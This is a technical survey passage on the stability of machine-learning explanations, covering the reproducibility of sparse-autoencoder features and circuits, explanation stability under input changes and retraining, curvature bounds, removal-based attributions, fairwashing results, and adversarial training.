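The explanations discussed so far connect a model's output to its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the computation between them. At each layer, a language model represents each word of its input as a list of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers have no clear meaning by themselves, because one number may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally with one meaning, such as "adverbs that express frequency". In this section, "feature" means one of these internal patterns, not an input such as income.

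An SAE is itself a small network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations a into a longer list z, which records how strongly each feature is present and consists mostly of zeros. The decoder uses z to rebuild the activations as â. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the space of activations, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training brings â as close as possible to a while keeping z sparse. An L1 SAE keeps z sparse by penalizing the sum of its entries. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 64 it describes each word with at most 64 features.

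SAE training starts from random weights, so retraining the SAE on the same fixed model can produce a different dictionary. This adds another sense of stability under retraining, because in the notation g(x; f, X, s) the explainer g changes while the model f stays the same, whereas work on the seed stability of attributions changes f. If a feature appears under one SAE seed but not another, it is hard to argue that the model itself uses it.

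### Matching features between runs

Two dictionaries can contain the same features in a different order, so a tester first has to pair them up. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose each of two runs finds three features, with these similarities:

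| | Run 2, feature 1 | Run 2, feature 2 | Run 2, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, feature B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Run 1, feature C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The best pairing is A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3. At the common threshold of 0.7, two of the three pairs count as matches. B is closer to feature 1 than to feature 2, but feature 1 is already paired with A. Some researchers skip the one-to-one rule and compare each feature with its nearest neighbour, which usually makes little difference.

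Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is unlikely to arise by chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair of features reached 0.7.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a stricter version of the test. It matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same activations of a small language model (Pythia 160M) in the same order, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

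Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about.

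Earlier studies had found features to be more stable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier studies, which found over 90% of features shared on GPT-2, used smaller dictionaries and L1 SAEs.

### Dictionary size

A very small dictionary gives a very different result. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs with only 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types of reasoning step. They trained one of these SAEs from five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3% of the features, or about 14 of the 15, matched at a threshold of 0.7.

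Dictionary size is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence, which removes much of the detail that a larger dictionary would have to describe. They also used a different model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a closer comparison of sizes:

| Features in the dictionary | k | Matched across seeds |
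|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% |

The largest dictionary also has twice the k of the others, so size may not explain the whole drop. Paulo and Belrose varied the two separately and found that increasing either one reduced the overlap. Lim and colleagues also found that stability fell as k rose. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a model with 512 activations per word, and called a feature stable if it had a match under both other seeds. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

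A toy experiment suggests why large dictionaries vary between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made artificial activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. The learned features matched to the true ones had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the average similarity between features from two runs was only 0.77. An SAE with more entries than it needs can learn several near-copies of one true feature, and which copies it learns depends on the seed.

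Too small a dictionary can also cause inconsistency. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on data generated from 800 features, the similarity between runs fell to 0.60. The 15-feature dictionary is surely smaller than the number of concepts in a reasoning model, yet it is stable, possibly because its features are all common ones. In a real language model, Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Frequency is only a rough guide to stability. In Lim and colleagues' data, using frequency to choose between a stable and an unstable feature picks out the stable one about 61% of the time.

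Large dictionaries can look stable if the runs aren't independent. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that about 84% of the features in its 16,384-feature SAEs had a similarity of at least 0.9 across seeds. More than 99.5% of the features also kept the same position in the dictionary. Positions are arbitrary when the starting weights are independent, so the two runs very probably began from the same dictionary.

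### Whether consistency should be required

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency for every SAE, alongside how well it reconstructs activations. If features recur across training runs, researchers can replicate findings and reuse feature labels instead of interpreting a new dictionary after every run. In many applications, people already assume that features recur. For example, someone who switches off a feature to remove a bias from a model assumes that the feature is more than an accident of one training run.

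Their measure is the average cosine similarity, ignoring signs, of the pairs that the Hungarian algorithm finds. In the three-feature example, it would be 0.70. A TopK SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M reached 0.80, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. However, they chose its settings to maximize consistency, so 0.80 is not typical.

The 0.80 is a mean similarity and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose report is a share of features, so the two can't be compared directly. But the features that Song and colleagues found seem to recur more often, since about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionary was half the size and came from a different part of the network, and its features had to match only in the decoder.

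They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with k features at a time, and no two different combinations of k features ever produce the same activations. If the data are varied enough, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their features. For a dictionary of d features, the guarantee requires k × C(d, k)² combinations. That is 940,800 for a toy dictionary with 16 features and k = 3, but their toy experiment reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true features with 50,000 data points, so the condition isn't necessary. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, however, and the theorem doesn't establish how consistent they will be.

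Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that a sparse autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of many ways to divide them up, and not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reach a similar view by comparing feature dictionaries of different sizes. Small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, and features in large dictionaries often break down into features from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

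The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a useful decomposition can be more or less reproducible. There is also evidence that different dictionaries may describe the same thing differently. Suppose one run finds three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No pair has a similarity above 0.67, so the test finds no shared features, even though both sets span the same space.

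In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) think this explains much of the instability. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The main directions of one run's unstable features described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. But by their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

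The unstable features also matter less. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Explanations of unstable features mentioned word fragments more often (39%, against 11% for stable ones), while stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

A control experiment in the same study may be the best argument for measuring consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Software could still write high-scoring explanations for the features, but few of the features recurred across seeds. A plausible explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned it, and a test with several seeds can expose features that it has not learned.

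### Making features more consistent

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE, but studies disagree about which type is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. In Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAE, which had about 62 active features per word, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. However, it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with k = 64. The studies may disagree because only some of them count features that are never active.

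In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) grouped the activations of an image model into clusters and required every feature to be a mixture of the cluster centres, with only small deviations. The average similarity of features between runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction. They report a similar trend after changing 5% or 10% of the training data.

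In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung trace this improvement to the starting point. Every run of the archetypal SAE begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries are identical before training starts. They gave an ordinary SAE the same advantage and measured the average distance between matched features, where lower is more consistent:

| | Image model | Language model |
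|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most consistent on both models. When both types started at random on the language model, the archetypal SAEs ended up about twice as far apart as the ordinary ones. These tests cover only one layer of one language model and one class of images, but they show that the original comparison was unfair.

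A shared starting point for training runs is useful to someone who only wants to reuse labels after retraining an SAE. But a recurring feature is then no longer evidence about the model, since it may have recurred because it was there from the beginning. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, in which two runs agree at the end, from "stabilization", in which they start apart and move closer together.

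In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that many features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have an encoder direction nearly perpendicular to their decoder direction, and that these features tend to be meaningless. Their training method forces the inner product of the two directions to equal 1 for every feature. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, SAEs trained this way were closer to one another throughout training than ordinary SAEs were.

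Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But this training also made some features less likely to recur, which suggests that some unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

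Training many SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur in others. Their best single predictor is "crowding", a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded features tended to be more stable, contrary to what they expected. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding identifies the stable one 82% of the time, and a combination of six statistics does so 87% of the time. Researchers can use these predictions to decide which features to trust less, though the predictions don't make the dictionary more consistent.

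### Circuits

A circuit is a subnetwork that is thought to perform a particular task, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes circuits as a way to show how components interact across layers, which a list of features can't do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) sets out how researchers find a circuit. They first choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out, and a measure of performance, then look for a small part of the network that behaves like the whole on that dataset.

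A network may contain more than one circuit that performs the same task. For example, a network could output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One group of units checks for "either input, but not both". A second group checks for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network outputs 1 if either group does. Deleting either group alone never changes the output, so each group is a perfect circuit for the task, even though the two share no units. A researcher who found only one group would correctly describe what the network computes but miss part of how it does so.

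Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that a trained network can have several equally valid explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and more than one valid interpretation of a given circuit. They also started with a proposed algorithm and tested whether changing the part of the network that stores one of its intermediate values changed the output as the algorithm predicts. Several different algorithms passed perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of the network equally well. Because these explanations already have perfect scores, better measurement can't settle which one is right, and researchers would need further criteria.

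The same method can find different circuits depending on which examples are in the dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) divide the process into three steps: scoring each connection's importance on each input, averaging the scores over a limited number of inputs, and deciding which connections to keep. The scores vary between inputs even when calculated exactly, which the researchers had enough compute to do only for two tasks on a small version of GPT-2. The last two steps can turn small fluctuations into different circuits. If the cut-off is 0.10, a connection that averages 0.101 over one sample of inputs and 0.099 over another will be only in the first circuit. They acknowledge that their comparison gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit may have a stable core even if its less important connections keep changing.

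*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with borderline components by repeating the search with random parts of the dataset deleted. It keeps a component only if it turns up often enough, and leaves doubtful ones undecided. Across 40 seeds and 100 classes of images, pairs of circuits for the same class had an average overlap of 0.973 by the Jaccard index. Each run used 1,000 random deletions, so much of the random variation averages out. The result shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the circuit is the only one that works, since the procedure could pick the same one of several equally good circuits every time.

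### Features shared by different models

The matching test compares directions within one model's activations, so it can't be applied unchanged to two models. Separately trained networks have no common coordinate system and may have different numbers of activations. For example, when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated a dictionary, its internal geometry stayed exactly the same, but none of its features matched.

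A tester can instead run both models on the same text and compare when their features are active. Lim and colleagues used this method to check their matches within one model. Matched features had a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had almost no correlation.

The evidence on separately trained models is mixed. Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Lim and colleagues, found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. Huh and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that most of the apparent overall convergence disappears once the similarity measures are calibrated, although the models still agree about which inputs are close to each other. For example, two models might both place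 "often" next to "frequently" but arrange larger groups of words quite differently.

Models with a common origin may share more features. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with directions trained to bring out the reasoning steps of a further-trained version. For versions trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base and further-trained models on mathematics problems, compared with 11% for versions trained to imitate another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Since they trained the directions separately in each base model, the result doesn't show that a base model and its further-trained version represent a reasoning step in the same way.

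Any comparison of features between models also needs a baseline, which is the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model. If that overlap is only 60%, then a 60% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models could mean that the models have all their features in common.

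## How the two kinds of stability relate to each other and to robust models

Suppose an applicant returns to the bank six months after a refusal. She earns slightly more than before, and the bank has retrained its model. Both changes can affect her explanation. If e(x; f) is the explanation of input x under model f, and 1 and 2 stand for old and new, then

‖e(x₂; f₂) − e(x₁; f₁)‖ ≤ ‖e(x₂; f₂) − e(x₁; f₂)‖ + ‖e(x₁; f₂) − e(x₁; f₁)‖

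This is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Only the input changes in the first term on the right, and only the model changes in the second.

In the linear loan model, suppose her income rises from $30,000 to $35,000, the background average stays at $50,000, and retraining raises the weight of income from 0.02 to 0.03 per thousand dollars. Her SHAP score for income goes from −0.40 to −0.45. The input part of this change is +0.15 and the model part is −0.20, so they nearly cancel. The total change is 0.05 in size, while the upper bound from the inequality is 0.35.

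The split also depends on whether we change her income or the model first. If we change her income first, under the old model, the parts are +0.10 and −0.15, so no single number measures how much of the change came from retraining. The first term in the inequality also uses the new model, so the bank's test of input stability on the old model doesn't limit it.

### Neither kind implies the other

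Suppose income and deposits are almost identical for every applicant in the data. Model A outputs twice the income, and model B outputs twice the deposits. Their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2) for every applicant, so both models have perfect input stability. But their predictions are so similar that a small change in the training data could make training produce B instead of A. Every applicant's gradient would then move by √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, and her most important feature would change from income to deposits.

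Adding x to the sine model from the first section gives an example of the opposite case, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x). Its gradient, 1 + cos(100x), falls from 2 to 0 within a distance of 0.032, so input stability is poor. If the bank retrains on the same data and training involves no randomness, it gets the same function, and every explanation stays the same.

That example is easy because the model doesn't change, but the same result can hold for a real update. Suppose the model always has the form a(x + 0.01 sin(100x)), and training chooses only a. If new data move a from 1 to 1.01, the gradient at any input changes by at most 0.02, but it still drops from about 2 to 0 between neighbouring inputs.

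If retraining changes the explanation of every input by at most δ, then max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a given radius, can rise by at most 2δ. For example, if it was 0.2 for the old model and δ is 0.1, it is at most 0.4 for the new one. But the bank would need to know that δ holds for every input near the applicant, and retraining tests usually report averages. This reasoning also fails for the Lipschitz ratio, because 2δ divided by a tiny distance is huge.

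### A shared cause

The two kinds of stability often respond to the same changes in training. A model with one layer and one unit shows why. For an input x, its output is H(w·x) and its gradient is H′(w·x)w, where w is the weights and H is the activation function. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses this model to show that the input stability of gradients depends on the curvature of H and the size of the weights.

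The same calculation works for a change in the weights. Let S be the largest slope of H and C its largest curvature. The gradient then changes by at most

C‖w‖² · ‖Δx‖ when the input changes by Δx

(S + C‖w‖‖x‖) · ‖Δw‖ when the weights change by Δw

Both limits contain C and ‖w‖, so a smoother activation function and smaller weights tighten both. For softplus, the smooth version of ReLU, C is β/4. When ‖w‖ = 2, lowering β from 10 to 1 lowers the first limit from 10‖Δx‖ to ‖Δx‖.

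The formulas also cover the two counterexamples. Models A and B have no curvature, so the first limit is zero, but the second still contains the term S‖Δw‖, which is 2.83. Repeating the sine model's training leaves the weights unchanged, so the second limit is zero, but C is 100.

Weight decay also helps when features can replace each other. Weights of (1, 1) give the same predictions as A and B when income equals deposits, but the sum of their squares is 2 instead of 4. A penalty on squared weights so favours (1, 1), even if one feature happens to look slightly more useful in a particular dataset. In Meyer and colleagues' theorem on fine-tuning, weight decay also limits how far the parameters can move.

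### Curvature in deep networks

For deep networks, the best-known account of unstable gradients comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They looked for small changes to an image that would make its explanation match a target of their choice while the output stayed the same. The program minimised

‖e(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

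where x′ is the altered image, t is the target explanation, and γ sets the importance of keeping the output fixed. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the network's classification never changed. The typical change in its output was about 0.001.

Their account starts from the set of inputs that produce the same output. This set is a surface, comparable to a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour. Along a straight contour, the uphill direction stays the same. Along a circle of radius 0.1, which has a curvature of 10, walking 0.05 turns it by about 29 degrees. In general,

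‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βK · d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are inputs on a surface where the output is constant, d is the distance between them along that surface, and λ is the surface's largest curvature nearby. The second inequality applies to softplus networks, and K depends on their weights. In ReLU networks, these surfaces are made of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

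Two images can be close in straight-line distance but far apart along a winding surface, so similar images can have very different gradients even where the curvature is moderate. The theorem also covers only the gradient's direction. In the one-feature sine model, the gradient is never negative, so its direction never changes, but its size still varies between 0 and 2.

The plain gradient of a fixed network is never longer than the network's Lipschitz constant, so such attacks can't change it by more than twice that constant. Within that limit, an attacker has great freedom over which pixels the map highlights. Sarpong and Commey summarise the attacks as showing that the change in the explanation can be made arbitrarily large, which can't be right for plain gradients.

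To counter manipulation, Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions and replace ReLU with softplus only when computing the explanation. With softplus's parameter β set to around 1, this largely undid the manipulation. For a one-layer network, they prove that the substitution is equivalent to averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. It needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations also had much less effect. However, the explanation then describes a slightly different function from the one that makes the decision.

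Another option is to train a smoother model. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, describe later work by Dombrowski's group that recommends weight decay, smooth activation functions and a direct penalty on curvature. Meyer and colleagues also recommend weight decay and smooth activation functions, to keep explanations stable after retraining. The evidence comes from separate experiments, in which Dombrowski's group altered the images and Meyer and colleagues altered the training data.

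### When the two kinds may conflict

The learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, may affect the two kinds of stability in opposite ways. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that a larger learning rate makes gradients more stable across similar inputs. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys of the loss, so training tends to end in a flat one, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Flatness in the parameters is connected to flatness in the inputs because a network's first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to an input has much the same effect as a small change to the weights.

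They prove that the largest curvature with respect to the input is then lower on average. The proof assumes a smooth loss, nearly converged training, and a condition on how the layers behave as the learning rate rises. In tests on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, larger learning rates gave competitive accuracy and more robust gradients with little extra computation. A direct penalty on curvature gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long to train.

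Meyer and colleagues found that higher learning rates made explanations less stable after retraining on noisy loan data. Higher learning rates could have this effect and still make explanations more similar across similar inputs, because parameters in a flat region of the loss can change more without raising the loss much, so retraining may move them further. The experiments on the two effects used different networks and data, so they don't establish a conflict. But a bank that raises its learning rate to make explanations more similar between applicants should check whether they become less similar between versions of the model.

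Lower curvature may not help with other kinds of explanation. One example is a transformer's attention weights, which show how much it draws on each word or image patch and add up to 1. If attention can move from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the explanation can change by 1.41. If attention must stay near (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the explanation can hardly change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the possible change grows as the network becomes able to concentrate its attention on fewer items, which larger learning rates encourage. The gains for gradients often failed to carry over to attention weights, but they did carry over when the usual attention was replaced by a kind whose weights don't have to add up to 1.

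### Explanations that remove features

SHAP and LIME compare predictions with and without some of the features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves robustness bounds for methods of this kind. The bounds depend on the model's slope instead of its curvature.

If the software fills in removed features with fixed values or random values from the background data, averaging over these values can't make the model steeper. The prediction therefore changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ between inputs x and x′, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. Each SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two such predictions, so it changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. With d features, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is at most 2√d L‖x − x′‖.

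The same two steps work for a change of model. If the old and new outputs never differ by more than Δ, each score changes by at most 2Δ. Adding the two parts gives

‖e(x₂; f₂) − e(x₁; f₁)‖ ≤ 2√d · (L‖x₂ − x₁‖ + Δ)

where L belongs to the new model. With 23 features and a Δ of 0.05, the model part can be as large as 0.48, so the bound is loose. The input part is no use for decision trees, whose outputs jump at each split and therefore have no finite L, but the model part still applies.

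In the sine model, SHAP is much more stable than the gradient. The SHAP score is f(x) minus the average prediction, and it changes by only 0.03 between the two neighbours with gradients of 2 and 0. So one explainer can have poor input stability even when another explainer is stable on the same model. Subhash and colleagues point out that the model's curvature is only part of the cause of poor input stability, because an explainer can change faster than the function it explains.

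### Models that agree only on the data

The Δ in this bound is the largest difference between the models' outputs over all possible inputs, including applicants who could never exist. Models A and B agree whenever income equals deposits, but for an applicant with an income of 1 and deposits of 0, A outputs 2 and B outputs 0. SHAP often creates such inputs when it mixes one applicant's income with another's deposits.

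Suppose an applicant has a value of 1 for both features, and the average of each is 0. Ordinary SHAP gives her scores of (2, 0) under model A and (0, 2) under model B. In the conditional version, where the filled-in values must fit the revealed ones, revealing her income also reveals her deposits, so she gets (1, 1) under both models. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that Δ needs to cover only realistic inputs for the conditional version.

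This protection weakens the guarantee for similar inputs. The constant L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change with the known ones. For two standardised normal features with correlation ρ, their formula gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). If L and B are both 1, the constants are:

| Correlation | Ordinary version | Conditional version |
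|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11.0 |

Choosing how to remove features therefore strengthens one guarantee and weakens the other. The explanations themselves may not have this trade-off. For example, when income and deposits are identical, the conditional bound is infinite, but an applicant with both features at t gets scores of (t, t), which change smoothly with t. The conditional version is also harder to estimate, and the proofs assume that the software calculates it exactly.

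Another of Lin and colleagues' bounds shows how much unrealistic inputs can matter. Suppose two models with outputs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.01 on realistic applicants, but 30% of the applicants SHAP generates are unrealistic. Their predictions with features removed can then differ by up to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 2 ≈ 0.61. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that models can behave differently on realistic and unrealistic inputs. They trained models that discriminate against real people but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look unbiased.

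Gradients have a similar weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, and gender now looks unimportant.

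Their general theorem says that if the data have d degrees of freedom within a space of D dimensions, some other model agrees with the original on all the data and has nearly any gradient explanation one chooses. With suitably scaled scores, the mean squared error between that model's explanation and the chosen one is at most d/D. The result is strong for images, where d is probably much smaller than D, but weak for a loan file with a few nearly independent features.

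Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. For A and B, whose gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), this gives (1, 1) in both cases. Their experiments concern models deliberately manipulated to give misleading explanations. Ordinary retraining also leaves the discarded part of the gradient undetermined, but without deliberate manipulation the changes may be much smaller.

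### Curves that describe a whole model

For global effect curves, close predictions are sometimes enough. A partial dependence curve is an average of predictions, so if the background data stay the same, the difference between two models' curves is just the average difference between their predictions. An average can't exceed the maximum, so, as Baniecki and colleagues prove,

|PD(x; f₁) − PD(x; f₂)| ≤ max |f₁ − f₂|

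Accumulated local effects, in their exact form, add up average slopes, so the corresponding bound uses the difference between the models' slopes:

|ALE(x; f₁) − ALE(x; f₂)| ≤ (x − x_min) · max |∂f₁/∂x − ∂f₂/∂x|

Here x_min is the feature's lowest value, and the maximum covers only realistic inputs. Close predictions don't guarantee close slopes. For example, the functions x and x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 1. In this case the slope differences cancel as the method adds them up, so its curves for the two functions stay within 0.02 of each other.

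With two features, they may not cancel. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data. One model outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₁ + 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)). The models agree on the data and differ by at most 0.01 elsewhere. But at every data point, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the first curve rises by 1 and the second by 2, which is the full difference that the bound allows. Software that measures changes in prediction across ten wide bands would miss most of this difference, because each band could contribute at most 0.02 to it.

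Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of three-layer networks, one layer after another, on six datasets. Accumulated local effects often changed less than partial dependence. A looser bound doesn't rule this out, because it only limits how large the changes can be. The noise was strong enough that the explanations should have changed a lot, so Baniecki and colleagues count the small changes as a failure.

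### Adversarial training

Researchers who work on robust models mostly want the predictions to stay the same. In adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2018, the program searches for the small change to each training input that does most damage, then trains the model on the altered inputs:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), over every δ of size at most ε

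where θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. Nothing in this formula mentions an explanation.

A prediction can be robust while its gradient is unstable. Suppose the bank approves an applicant if x + 0.01 sin(100x) is positive. At x = 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the decision, but a change of 0.032 can move the gradient from nearly 2 to nearly 0. If the bank instead approves an applicant when 1000x is positive, the gradient is the same everywhere, but an applicant at x = 0.001 loses her approval if x falls by slightly more than 0.001.

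In practice, adversarial training does seem to improve gradient explanations. Jyoti and colleagues trace this research to findings such as Etmann and colleagues' (2019) observation that a more robust network's gradient map tends to resemble the image more closely. In a later comparison of four ResNet-50 networks, those trained against stronger attacks had less noisy gradient maps. The survey reports that robust networks did better with gradient-based explainers but not with those that remove parts of the input. These findings mostly concern how clear or focused the maps are, which is different from stability.

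Chalasani and colleagues found a more direct link to stability. They studied single-layer models and used integrated gradients to divide a change in the *loss* among the features. At the most damaging input, every feature's change increases the loss, so the sizes of the attributions add up to the whole increase. This gives

ordinary loss + largest total attribution = largest loss under attack

For these models, adversarial training is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on how much the loss attributions can change. The result doesn't cover deep networks. It also applies only to attributions of the loss, while an applicant would normally see attributions of her score.

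Some newer methods target explanations directly. Chen and colleagues (2019) penalized the difference between an image's integrated gradients before and after an attack. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. In their 2026 comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adversarial training needed a second backward pass through the network at each step, which slows training. They also found that the stability of attributions depends heavily on the training settings, which few earlier papers had reported. Some older comparisons may therefore partly reflect differences in settings.

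These methods protect against changes to the input of a fixed model. Whether adversarial training also keeps explanations stable after retraining could depend on the type of attack. If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the largest possible change in a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 2 for model A, model B and the compromise (1, 1), so training does not favour the compromise. If the attacker is instead limited to a change of Euclidean length ε, the largest possible change in the score is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This length is 2 for models A and B but 1.41 for the compromise, so training favours the compromise, as weight decay does.

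Robust predictions may also need large models. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure robustness as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a classifier that fits noisy training data almost perfectly can have a large average distance only if it has on the order of n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of dimensions. For 10,000 loan applications with 23 features, that is around 230,000 parameters. In their experiments on images, wider networks had both larger distances and higher accuracy. The theory and experiments cover only predictions. With extra parameters, there could also be more ways for a retrained model to reach the same predictions, so this kind of robustness need not make explanations more stable.

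### Distribution shift

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) describes a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. It does well on ordinary photographs but isn't robust to distribution shift, because it fails on cows away from grass. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal this problem, but a faithful explanation could do so before the shift.

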